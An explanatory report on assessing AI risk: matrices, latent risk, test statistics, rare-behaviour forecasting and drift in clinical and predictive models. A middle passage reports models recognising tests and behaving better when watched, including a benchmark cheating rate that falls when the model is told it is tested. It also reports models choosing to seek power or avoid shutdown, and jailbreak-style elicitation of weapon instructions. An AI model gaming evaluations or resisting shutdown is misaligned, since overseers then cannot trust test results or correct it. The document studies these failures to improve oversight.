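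Such a pattern is plausible in practice because organisations work hardest to prevent their worst accidents, which makes them rare. Vatanpour and colleagues therefore tested the critique on twelve infections that patients could catch from blood transfusions in Canada. The more severe infections were indeed much rarer (a correlation of −0.81), but the matrix still put the real infections in the right order, with every medium risk above every low one. The researchers produced a reversal only by inventing extra hazards from a curve fitted to the data. However, the matrix was so coarse that its "low" category contained risks that differed by a factor of about 1,000.

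This is one small test, and the researchers assigned the severity scores themselves. It suggests that the worst errors may be uncommon, but that a single category can hide enormous differences in severity.

Defenders usually say that matrices are quick and prompt discussion. Talbot (2018) considers them very effective for getting timely results in a workshop, but admits that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. *AI Harmonics* (2025) adds that ranked scales can give reproducible priorities when there is little data, as in cyber risk. Vatanpour and colleagues would also keep matrices, provided that people use them to inform decisions rather than to make them.

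These are good reasons to use a matrix in a first meeting, but a reproducible result can still be wrong. If every assessor uses the same faulty formula, they will all agree on the same wrong order. NVIDIA's defence has this weakness. Simkin and colleagues say that the exact amount of each risk provides little insight and that comparing risks across models is far more valuable, but multiplying ranks makes those comparisons unreliable.

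Better matrix design can help somewhat. *The Risk Matrix*, a leaflet from the Winton Centre at the University of Cambridge, describes a matrix whose cells get bigger as the risk increases. Members of the public who used it correctly answered only 11 of 18 questions about comparing risks, though a simple calculation could answer them all.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing ranks with real quantities and probability distributions. At the feasibility stage, a hospital doesn't have the data for a precise distribution, but it can estimate a range. "Between one wrong dose in 100 letters and one in 10,000" is more useful than "low" because it shows how little the team knows and lets the readiness assessors narrow the range with test results.

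### Judging the first assessment fairly

A different second rating often doesn't mean that the first one was a mistake. If assessors gave the letter system a 20% chance of a serious flaw and it then failed the test, their estimate may still have been a good one, because about one in five of the projects they rate at 20% should turn out to have a serious flaw. A manager can judge the assessors much better on 50 projects rated at 20% than on one. About ten of the 50 should be flawed, and 25 would suggest that the assessors were far too optimistic.

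Paz (2025), who studies why engineering students drop out, suggests a rule called "temporal observation discipline" in *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*. To judge whether they could have predicted that a student would leave, researchers must use only the information available at the time, not what they learned afterwards. Paz hasn't tested the idea on AI assessments, but the reason for it applies there too.

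Assessors should be judged by what they could have known at the time, which is a stricter standard than what they did know. The hospital's assessors deserve criticism for missing the scanned notes, because someone could have phoned the pharmacy at the design stage and learned that a tenth of prescriptions existed only in that form. It would be unfair to criticize them for failing to predict how many wrong doses the clinicians would miss in the new drafts, because there were no drafts to test yet.

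Anthropic's February rating is somewhere in between. The missing logs made the gap hard to find by looking for suspicious conversations. But someone at the company had created the setting that turned off the filters, and a list of every way people could reach the models would have included the contractors' platforms. Anthropic probably could have found the gap in February with a more thorough search.

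Managers can apply this standard later only if the dated copy of the preliminary assessment lists the evidence, the assumptions and the unanswered questions. When the assessors learn more, they should add the corrected rating next to the original. The list of unanswered questions is especially valuable because with it, people can't later claim that nobody could have known. For example, if "Are all prescriptions in the electronic record?" was on the list for six months and nobody asked the pharmacy, the failure is obvious.

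Managers also need to respond well when assessors correct a rating. Assessors who expect only blame for a correction have a good reason to leave the old rating alone. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026), a commentary on the August report, credits the company with disclosing a lot that it didn't have to, some of it alarming.

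## Latent risk and whether it appears only when a system adapts

A careful assessment can still miss a danger that nothing has set off yet. NIST wrote in 2023 that some risks may be latent at a given time and "may increase as AI systems adapt and evolve", but it didn't define "latent" or give an example.

That statement is still in force. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) carries a notice that a revision is in progress. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, none of which affects the statement about latent risk. NIST's AI topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), still listed the framework after an update on 30 September 2026.

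Latent risks can appear even if a system does not adapt. A reader could easily take NIST to mean that they appear only when it does, but NIST's claim is weaker.

### Latent, new and undetected risks

When a harm comes to light after release, it helps to ask whether the danger was already in the system and whether it was already hurting anyone. The answers lead to different remedies:

| Kind of risk | What it means | Example at the hospital | What could have found it |
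|---|---|---|---|
| Latent | The system could already cause the harm, but the conditions for it haven't occurred | The software matches letters to patients by surname and date of birth, and no two current patients share both | A test with two invented patients who do |
| New | A later change created the potential for harm | The software staff connect the letter system to the calendar, so it can now cancel an operation | An assessment of the change, since no test of the old system could have found it |
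| Undetected | The harm already occurs, but the assessment missed it | Faint decimal points vanish from some scanned notes, and the testers used only clear scans | A check of real letters against the original prescriptions |

Some cases are harder to classify because the category depends on how much the system is used. Suppose a random fault garbles one letter in a million. The hospital sends 50,000 letters a year, so it can expect one garbled letter every 20 years, and it is reasonable to call the risk latent. A national service that sends 10 million letters a year with the same software would garble about ten of them, so there the risk is undetected.

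A safeguard can also fail long before anyone gets hurt. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were off, undetected, on its contractors' platforms for almost a year. The company's search found no clearly concerning misuse, so as far as anyone knows the harm remained latent.

If criminals learn to hide instructions in scanned documents, their new attack exploits a weakness the system already had, so the risk was latent. But calling a risk latent whenever someone can imagine conditions that would cause harm would give almost any system a latent risk of almost anything. A practical rule is to call a risk latent if it could arise with only different inputs, users or surroundings, and new if it requires a change to the system itself.

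Even this rule is hard to apply to fine-tuning. A model may contain the information needed to make a poison but refuse to provide it. If further training removes the refusals, the risk counts as new under the rule, although the information was in the model from the start. Assessors can deal with this by recording what information the model contains separately from what it will currently do.

### The argument from untested conditions

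The case for taking latent risk seriously has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Tests sample a limited set of conditions.
2. Some harms need conditions that are absent from the tests.
3. Use and adaptation supply those conditions.
4. Therefore, an assessment before release cannot rule these harms out.

If some harms lie outside what the tests cover, the tests can't rule them out. This is true without considering use or adaptation, which are in the argument to show that the gap matters. A letter system that fails only for patients over 150 years old has a fault that no ordinary test would find, but the hospital can ignore it because it has no such patients.

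The conclusion is too strong in one respect, because an assessment can include more than tests. If the software copies every dose from the prescription record and the model cannot write one, assessors can rule out an invented dose by examining the design, without sampling any letters. But this kind of argument depends on an accurate description of the system, and the hospital's version failed once staff let the model read scanned notes.

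Testers run too few cases, and they may also run the wrong kind. Test sets for language models typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*). Tests also tend to cover only part of the system. Rismani and colleagues found that 57.3% of measures for responsible AI examine the model and only 3% examine the full system (cited in Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026, *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*).

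### What a clean test can rule out

Simple statistics show what too few cases can mean. Suppose testers run a system 3,000 times and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound, a conventional limit on how high the failure rate could plausibly be:

**(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1%**

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After n tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. This is why the hospital's 300 error-free discharge letters could not rule out an error rate of nearly 1%.

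If people use the system 10 million times a day, a rate of 0.1% means 10,000 failures a day. The real number could be far lower, or zero, but the test can't distinguish a perfect system from one that fails 10,000 times a day. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the testers would need 30 million clean results, equal to three days of use.

The 95% means that if the true rate were above 0.1%, a test of this length would catch at least one failure at least 95% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the system's true rate is below 0.1%. To calculate that chance, assessors would need to combine the test result with an initial estimate using Bayes' rule.

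The calculation also depends on four assumptions, and in practice each of them can fail:

| Assumption | How it could fail | Effect on the bound |
|---|---|---|
| The tests are independent | The testers write ten versions of each of 300 cases, and all ten pass or fail together | It rises to 1%, or 100,000 failures a day |
| The testers notice every failure | They notice half | It rises to 0.2%, or 20,000 failures a day |
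| The test cases are a random sample of real use | The testers write tidy requests, and the public doesn't | It no longer applies to real use |
| The system stays the same | The developer replaces the model | It applies only to the old model |

Testers can fix the first two problems with more cases and better checking. The other two are more serious because more tests of the same kind would not help.

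A test that finds no failures is still good evidence against common ones, which is often what a hospital most needs to know. How much rare failures matter depends on the harm they cause. One fatal dose would be far worse than ten thousand clumsy sentences a day.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

A language model's answers vary, so the same question might get 999 refusals and one dangerous answer. A tester who asks it once will probably record a pass. Jones and colleagues learn more from a small test by measuring the chance that each question brings out a dangerous answer, which they call its elicitation probability. They then study how the highest of these probabilities grows as the set of questions gets larger.

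The growth tends to follow a pattern. Write each probability as a power of ten, so that one in 10,000 is 10⁻⁴. Each time the number of questions grows tenfold, the size of the exponent shrinks by about the same proportion. In this invented example it shrinks by a quarter:

| Number of questions | Size of the exponent | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% | Test |
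| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.56% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2.1% | Forecast |

The testers' most effective question would have worked only once in a thousand tries, but they could predict that a much larger set would contain one that works about once in fifty. The actual method transforms the results so that they follow a straight line, then fits a line to the ten highest.

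Small probabilities also add up. If each of 10,000 questions has a one in 10,000 chance of getting a dangerous answer, the chance of getting at least one is about 63%, even though no single question looks risky.

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues generated questions meant to extract instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances from Claude models. From samples of 100 to 1,000 questions, they forecast how likely the worst question among as many as 90,000 was to succeed. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. A forecast that is too low gives a developer false confidence, and theirs was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

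The average error was much larger, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed badly. Many of those misses probably didn't matter much in practice. The experiments mostly measured the chance of one exact sentence, which was often tiny, and the forecasts were off by less than two percentage points on average.

The method also worked fairly well for forecasting how often a model, tested with 100,000 different sets of instructions, would choose to seek power or avoid being shut down. But these were multiple-choice questions, and a model may behave differently when carrying out a real task.

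These experiments used models from 2024 and never forecast more than about a thousand times beyond the sample. More importantly, the test questions and the "deployment" questions came from the same source, and Jones and colleagues say they did not study what happens when real users ask different things. Their method therefore works well when a test has too few cases, but it doesn't solve the problem of test cases that differ in kind from those in real use.

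Later researchers have tried to measure rare behaviour directly. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers much more often. They then correct for how much more likely the unsafe version was to produce each answer. For example, if 10% of the unsafe version's answers are harmful and each of these is 1,000 times likelier than from the original model, the original's rate is one in 10,000. This method can need only a few hundred samples where ordinary sampling would need many thousands. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes forecasting and direct estimation as complementary, because forecasting helps to predict when failures will emerge at scale and direct estimation gives a precise probability for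 a particular event.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) describes a method called deployment simulation, which makes test cases more like real use. It takes past conversations with identifying details removed, deletes the old model's reply, has the new model write another and checks the new reply for misbehaviour. In tests with GPT-5 models, the method correctly predicted 92% of the time whether a type of error would become more or less common, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*.

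That is an impressive result for behaviour that is already fairly common. But the method can't measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages, according to *OpenAI's Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026). At 10 million messages a day, a harm just below that limit would occur almost 50 times daily. The conversations also come from people using the old model, so if the new one is good enough that people start trusting it with their medicines or their money, those requests won't be in the archive.

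### Conditions that testers leave out

Some harms depend on a combination of factors that testers never examined together. Davis and colleagues give the example of the Boeing 737 MAX 8, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Engineers had updated the control software and put it into service without adequate review, and the pilots lacked the training to counter its errors. The software could easily have passed a test with a pilot who already knew about the problem.

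Aerospace engineers normally guard against this by testing at the level where the fault would occur, so a fault that involves the whole system needs a test of the whole system. AI assessors have less experience testing this way. Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents and found only 58 about audits that examine how the parts of an AI system work together. Nearly two-thirds of those proposed a new approach instead of applying an existing one.

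The missing conditions will also plausibly arise during use, though this varies greatly between systems. A public chatbot will eventually receive nearly every kind of request. The hospital's letter system processes only the hospital's own records, and its software can reject anything else. A deployer can therefore prevent some latent risks from causing harm by narrowing what the system is allowed to do. This works best for conditions the deployer controls and less well for drift, because the hospital can't stop its patients from getting older or its doctors from changing how they write their notes.

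### Whether adaptation is necessary

Testers can often elicit a latent risk before a system has adapted, by deliberately supplying the condition the risk needs to appear. For example, OpenAI tests a version of a model that almost never refuses.

Jones and colleagues point out that elicitation may turn up examples of bad behaviour too rare ever to occur in practice, or may miss common ones because testers looked in the wrong place. Testers should therefore estimate how likely real users are to get any dangerous response they find, and be careful about calling a model safe if they find none.

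Long simulations can reveal harms that take many steps to develop. OpenAI learned this from a model it used internally for long tasks. After several incidents, it paused the deployment and built new tests from the failures it had seen. Versions of the model that did better on these tests also behaved more safely in real use. OpenAI recommends that tests last as long as the tasks people will give the model, since a series of steps can be harmful even if each step looks acceptable.

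This is encouraging evidence that a good simulation can bring out latent risks. However, OpenAI knew which tests to write only after the model had misbehaved in real work, and a developer with no such incidents would have to guess what to test.

Staged release is a compromise between testing and full release. Suppose a service with 10 million daily uses opens first to 1% of its users, for 100,000 uses a day. A failure that happens once in 10,000 uses will occur about ten times on the first day, when relatively few people are exposed. But a failure that happens once in 10 million uses will take about 100 days to appear, and few companies will wait that long. After full release, it will occur about once a day.

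The first users may also be unrepresentative. People who volunteer to try a new service are probably more skilled and more forgiving than those who join later. If the hospital starts with a ward that asked for the letter system, it may learn little about wards where staff never wanted it. Some harms also depend more on how long a system is used than on how many people use it. A month-long staged release, for example, cannot show how carefully clinicians will read drafts after six months.

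Other latent risks appear even when the system stays the same. If a drug company launches a medicine whose name looks almost identical to an older one's, a hospital's model could start to confuse the two drugs.

Attackers are the clearest example, because they keep looking for weaknesses after the developer has stopped. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) proves that no finite set of guardrails can protect an AI system against every possible malicious prompt. The proof extends the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 result that any finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unproved.

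The proof shows that such a prompt exists, but not how to find one or how long that would take. A weakness that would cost an attacker a billion dollars to find poses little danger to a hospital. Vassilev accepts this and proposes that defenders aim to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford. In June NIST, where he works, set out three ways to do this: search constantly for new attacks, keep updating the guardrails, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. All three continue after release, so a readiness assessment can check that the plans and staff for them exist, but it can't replace them.

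A latent risk can appear when a system adapts, but it can also appear without adaptation. Some harms occur only under conditions that assessors didn't reproduce before release, and those conditions may arise later through wider use, changes outside the system or adaptation. Elicitation, simulation and staged release reduce the number of such harms, and good design can eliminate particular ones, but passing every test doesn't prove that none are left.

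This is a reason to keep checking AI systems, but not a special reason to keep them off the market, since the same is true of bridges and medicines.

### Models that recognise tests

A language model can sometimes tell that it is being tested and may then behave differently, whereas a valve behaves the same way on a test bench as in a pipe under the same physical conditions. If the model does behave differently, real use is a condition that the tests don't include. Under the rule of three, 3,000 tests without a failure would limit how often the model fails in tests, but not how often it fails elsewhere.

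*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports that models often recognise that they are being tested, guess at the test's purpose and occasionally behave differently as a result. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick and tentative experiment in which telling Claude Fable 5.2 it was in a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut its cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

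*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed some of the model's internal signals that a situation was fake or suspicious, it mentioned being in a test less often and misbehaved more. This suggests that ordinary tests had made the model look safer than it was, although suppressing those signals could have affected its behaviour in other ways.

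Tests can also make a model look worse. Hsu and Arnesen compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did better in real use than in the safety tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but correctly explaining the test's purpose raised its score substantially, and a wrong explanation lowered it. Models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly had the largest gaps between their test and real-use performance.

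This seems to conflict with the result for Fable 5.2, which changed its behaviour when told about a benchmark. But it was also told that the benchmark measured how agents behave, which is a strong hint about the purpose. Both results are consistent with a model adjusting its behaviour to cues about what the testers want. An assessor therefore can't correct for test recognition by making every score a little worse, because the error may be in either direction.

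The better remedy is to compare tests with real use. OpenAI has started to track the gap between the two, and replaying real conversations should give a model fewer clues that it is in a test. The hospital could do both on a small scale. It could test the letter system on old cases with the names removed, since invented patients tend to have unrealistically tidy records. After launch, a pharmacist could check a random sample of drafts before clinicians correct them, and compare the error rate with the rate in the tests. If one draft in 1,000 had a wrong dose in the tests and the pharmacist finds one in 100, the board should stop relying on the test result, even if nobody can yet explain the difference.

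## How predictive systems change through drift and feedback

Comparing tests with real use is easier when a system produces a score instead of a written letter. A hospital alert might estimate a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and records usually show within days whether the patient had it. Banks can check whether borrowers repaid their loans, and police can check where crimes occurred, though both checks are less reliable than they look. Organisations have used such systems for years, so there is good evidence on how the systems change after release.

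Developers train some predictive models once, and these stay fixed while the world around them changes. They retrain others on new data, so those models change too. Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model, from the American medical records company Epic, uses the same formula everywhere, while version 2 is trained on data from each hospital's own patients (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*).

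### Covariate shift and concept drift

Write x for a model's inputs, such as a patient's temperature, and y for the right answer, such as whether the patient has sepsis. The chance of seeing a particular combination is:

**p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x)**

Here p(x) is how common the inputs are, and p(y | x) is the chance of each answer given those inputs. Either part can change:

- In covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y | x) stays the same.
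- In concept drift, p(y | x) changes.

Suppose a very simple alert flags every patient with a fever, and that 2% of patients without a fever have sepsis. Among 1,000 patients, the results might be:

| | At first | After covariate shift | After concept drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a fever | 100 | 300 | 100 |
| Share of them with sepsis | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| Correct alerts | 30 | 90 | 10 |
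| False alarms | 70 | 210 | 90 |
| Missed cases of sepsis | 18 | 14 | 18 |

The covariate shift could happen because the hospital starts to admit sicker patients. Each alert is as likely to be right as before, but the nurses have three times as many to deal with. The concept drift could happen because a new virus becomes the usual cause of fever. Nine in ten alerts are now wrong, but a manager who only counts them wouldn't notice because the number stays at 100.

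Covariate shift can also make a model less accurate if the new patients are of a kind the model never handled well. Real events often involve both kinds of change.

### Sepsis alerts before and during the pandemic

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested version 1 of Epic's model on the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. These patients had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 7% of those stays.

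In the study, Epic's model had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.63. AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring would get 0.5 and a perfect model would get 1. Epic's model raised alerts in 18% of the hospital stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only about one alert in eight was correct.

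Epic had reported much better results. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the researchers objected that Epic defined sepsis using only billing codes, though they did not think its analysis was wrong.

The model was probably a poor fit for this hospital from the start, which makes the problem an undetected risk rather than drift. Epic had released the model only in 2018, and the pandemic had not begun. The hospital could have discovered the problem before switching on any alerts by running the model on old records.

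Later research at the University of Michigan suggests one reason for the poor results. The model did no better than chance when given only data from before patients with sepsis had received treatment or tests (*Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024). It may have been picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. If so, it could get even worse once doctors relied on it, because if they waited for an alert before ordering tests, the model would lack the evidence that triggers the alert.

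Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, found that the share of patients who set off the model's alert each day rose from 9% to 21% between three weeks before each health system's first case of COVID-19 and three weeks after it.

Part of the increase came from a 35% fall in the number of patients after hospitals cancelled routine operations. If the number of alerts had stayed the same, the share would still have risen to 14%. But daily alerts also rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363.

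These counts can't show whether the alerts became less accurate, and the researchers did not measure that. The hospitals may have had more very ill patients (covariate shift), or COVID-19 may have produced the same measurements as bacterial sepsis (concept drift). The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported that there were too many, without waiting to find out the cause. That was reasonable, since even correct alerts can overwhelm a ward.

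Epic released version 2 of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, each of which had tuned the model on its own past patients. Version 2's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1 in the same study.

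This is a clear improvement, but the results varied a lot between sites. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to raise an alert at a score of 14 and another at 37. Even then, only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. A hospital therefore can't safely copy another's threshold and needs its own readiness assessment. The study also left out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, because those patients met the criteria within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet. Epic says more than 100 organisations were still using version 1 in August 2025.

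### How quickly fixed models get worse

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt to measure how models degrade over time. They trained four standard types of model on 32 datasets, simulated thousands of releases, and measured how the error changed with time since training. Models got worse in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset.

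That figure does not apply to AI in general. Of the 32 datasets, 26 were about flight delays or share prices, and the rest covered the weather in Basel and waiting times at hospital clinics. Every model predicted a number, so the study offers no direct evidence about medical alerts or credit decisions.

Vela and colleagues also argue that ageing is a separate phenomenon from drift, because models failed even on data without abrupt changes. This seems wrong for a fixed model. Its average error can show a lasting increase only if the mix of cases, p(x), or the right answers for those cases, p(y | x), have changed, perhaps gradually. More usefully, they found that drift harms some models much more than others. On one dataset, a linear model remained accurate while a neural network began to fail after a year.

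Newer studies follow systems in use. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) examined a fixed model that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to predict which patients will enter hospital or die within 90 days. They calculated its scores for more than five million veterans a year and found no significant drift between 2016 and 2018. By 2020, however, the share of high-risk patients who went on to have one of these outcomes had fallen from 18.3% to 14.3%.

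Most of the fall has a simple explanation. "High-risk" meant roughly the top 10% of scores, whatever the scores were, and the outcomes themselves had become rarer, falling from 3.8% of patients to 3.0%. In both years the model caught about 48% of them:

**0.48 × 3.8% ÷ 10% ≈ 18%, and 0.48 × 3.0% ÷ 10% ≈ 14%**

The model's AUC stayed stable, meaning it still ranked patients about as well as before. But its high-risk list included more people who did not need help, and its estimates for the highest-risk patients had become less accurate.

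Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, found a steadier decline in four unchanged systems at one large healthcare organisation. The AUC of its sepsis model was 0.80 before deployment, 0.79 in the first six months and 0.75 after that. Its calibration worsened sooner. A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match the actual rates, so that about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% develop sepsis. One measure of this, the calibration slope, should be 1, and a lower value means that the predictions are too extreme. The slope fell from 0.99 to 0.86 and then to 0.69, so a hospital that tracked only the AUC would have noticed the problem months late.

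Worse calibration was much more strongly associated with missing and delayed data than with changes in the patients. For example, the model might have to produce a score before laboratory results arrive. This is only an association in four anonymous systems, but it is plausible, and it suggests that a hospital should tell whoever monitors its models when it changes how staff enter data.

Some models lose little performance. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* reports only a modest fall in AUC for a model that predicts deaths after surgery. No single review interval would suit all these systems. Annual checks would have been more than enough for the veterans' model before the pandemic, but far too infrequent for a sepsis alert in April 2020.

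### When a system's decisions shape its data

Retraining a model can correct for drift, but it can also create a feedback loop. A bank learns who repays only from the people it lends to, and police discover crimes mainly where they patrol. If a model guides lending or patrols and is then retrained on the resulting records, its earlier predictions affect its later ones.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, show how this can happen with a simple model. Imagine two districts, A and B, with the same crime rate, and an urn containing one A ball and one B ball. Each day a police officer draws a ball, visits that district and puts the ball back. If the visit uncovers a crime, the officer adds another ball for the same district. Suppose half of all visits uncover a crime. The first four days might go like this:

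| Day | Balls in the morning | Chance of visiting A | District visited | Crime found? | Balls in the evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 A, 1 B | 50% | A | Yes | 2 A, 1 B |
| 2 | 2 A, 1 B | 67% | A | No | 2 A, 1 B |
| 3 | 2 A, 1 B | 67% | A | Yes | 3 A, 1 B |
| 4 | 3 A, 1 B | 75% | A | Yes | 4 A, 1 B |

On day 5, the officer has an 80% chance of going to A, even though the districts are equally dangerous and nobody has looked at B. More data won't reliably correct this. From this starting point, the long-run share of visits to A is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%.

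Unequal crime rates can make things worse. Ensign and colleagues prove that if visits uncover a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% in B, the officer will eventually go only to B, but this can take a very long time. Relative to its size, B's pile of balls grows only 1.1 times as fast as A's, so the ratio of B to A grows as the tenth root of A's growth. If the urn starts with ten balls of each kind, A's pile has to grow about 3.5 billion-fold (9¹⁰) before B has 90% of the balls. When the crime rates are this close, early luck matters much more than the runaway effect.

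The effect develops faster when the gap between districts is larger. Ensign and colleagues ran a 1,000-day simulation using estimates of drug use in two districts of Oakland, California. The simulated police ended up going only to the district with the higher estimate, which should have received 56.7% of the visits.

Their remedy is to ignore some of the crimes that police discover. If the officer goes to A 80% of the time, the system discards 80% of the crimes found there and 20% of those found in B. In the example, A and B then each gain a ball on 8% of days (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 for A and 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 for B). In the simulations, this brought the predictions close to the true crime rates. Including crimes that residents reported also reduced the error but did not remove it.

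These are simulations, so they show that runaway feedback is possible but not how common it is in real police forces. They also assume that discovered and reported crimes reflect the true crime rates. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that the remedy might not work if that assumption is false.

This example fits NIST's statement that risks may increase as systems adapt, because the imbalance grows only if the system keeps updating. But assessors can look for this risk before deployment by asking at the design stage whether the system's decisions affect which data it will receive, and by simulating years of updates.

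### When repeated retraining settles down

A prediction can also change the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that expects an applicant to default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes a default more likely.

They call a model performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. Write θ for the model's settings, D(θ) for the data that arise when people use that model, and ℓ(Z; θ) for its error on a case Z. A stable model, θ\*, meets this condition:

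**θ\* = the θ that gives the lowest average ℓ(Z; θ) when the cases Z come from D(θ\*)**

Retraining a stable model on its own data gives the same model again.

Suppose the real default rate is 10% plus half the rate the bank predicts. The bank first predicts 10%, and 15% of borrowers default. It retrains and predicts 15%, and 17.5% default. The next prediction is 17.5%, and 18.75% default. The predictions approach 20%, where the predicted and real rates match, because 10% plus half of 20% is 20%.

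They settle because each change in the prediction changes the outcome by only half as much. More generally, Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles if the data react weakly enough to changes in the model. The condition is ε < γ/β, where ε is the strength of the data's reaction, γ is how steeply the measure of error rises as the model moves away from the best fit, and β is how abruptly the slope of that error changes.

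If each change in the bank's prediction instead changed the default rate by 1.2 times as much, the prediction would climb until it reached 100%. Other systems could swing back and forth forever. For example, a forecast of heavy traffic might send drivers to another road, and the next forecast, of a clear road, might bring them all back. Using data from several earlier rounds can make retraining settle in more cases, as Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) show in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*.

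A stable model can still be a bad one. The bank's final prediction of 20% is perfectly accurate, but half of the defaults happen only because of the prediction. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that a stable model can have the largest prediction error of any available model when each is judged on the data it would produce. The theory also assumes that the same model always leads to the same data. A recession could break that assumption and make a credit model unstable years after it had stopped changing.

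### Monitoring when outcomes are late or altered

Monitoring is hardest when nobody yet knows whether the predictions were right. In Kopanitsa's study, the hospital usually knew within three days whether a patient had gone into intensive care, but confirming a diagnosis took two to eight weeks. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays.

In the meantime, staff can watch the inputs and the scores. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) built a detector for a model that predicts deaths in hospital. The detector compares the model's recent outputs with earlier ones, so it doesn't require data on which patients died. On records from seven Toronto hospitals, it found shifts when staff changed how often they ordered two blood tests. It found no shift in the pandemic period as a whole, but found one in April 2020 when the researchers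 checked 14 days at a time. Updating the model whenever the detector found a shift improved its predictions during the pandemic.

Such a detector is good at finding covariate shift but can miss concept drift. In the fever example, the alert flagged 100 patients both before and after the new virus arrived. Only checking the patients would show that the number of them with sepsis had fallen from 30 to 10. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* also warns that indirect monitoring may miss drift that matters to patients.

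Waiting for the outcomes doesn't solve the problem if the system's decisions have changed them. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain advanced cancer. To reduce overtreatment, the hospital starts to treat only the patients with the longest survival predicted by a model. These are the patients with slow-growing tumours, but radiotherapy works better on fast-growing ones.

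With invented numbers, the results could look like this:

| | Before the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Slow tumours: alive after six months | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Fast tumours: alive after six months | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Twenty more patients die, but a monitor that checked only the AUC would report that the model had improved, because the two groups now differ more.

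A helpful model can have the opposite problem. If a sepsis alert leads doctors to treat patients in time, many of those patients never develop sepsis, so the alerts look like false alarms. Retraining the model on these records could make it rate similar patients as low-risk. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) demonstrates this kind of bias with a numerical example. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show, in a simplified setting, that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for decisions, because it can't have changed any outcomes.

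Hospitals therefore need to monitor what happens to patients as well as whether the predictions come true. They should also record which patients received treatment, so that statisticians can try to adjust for its effects. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) discusses methods for this, but an adjustment may be wrong if the records omit a reason why doctors treated some patients and not others.

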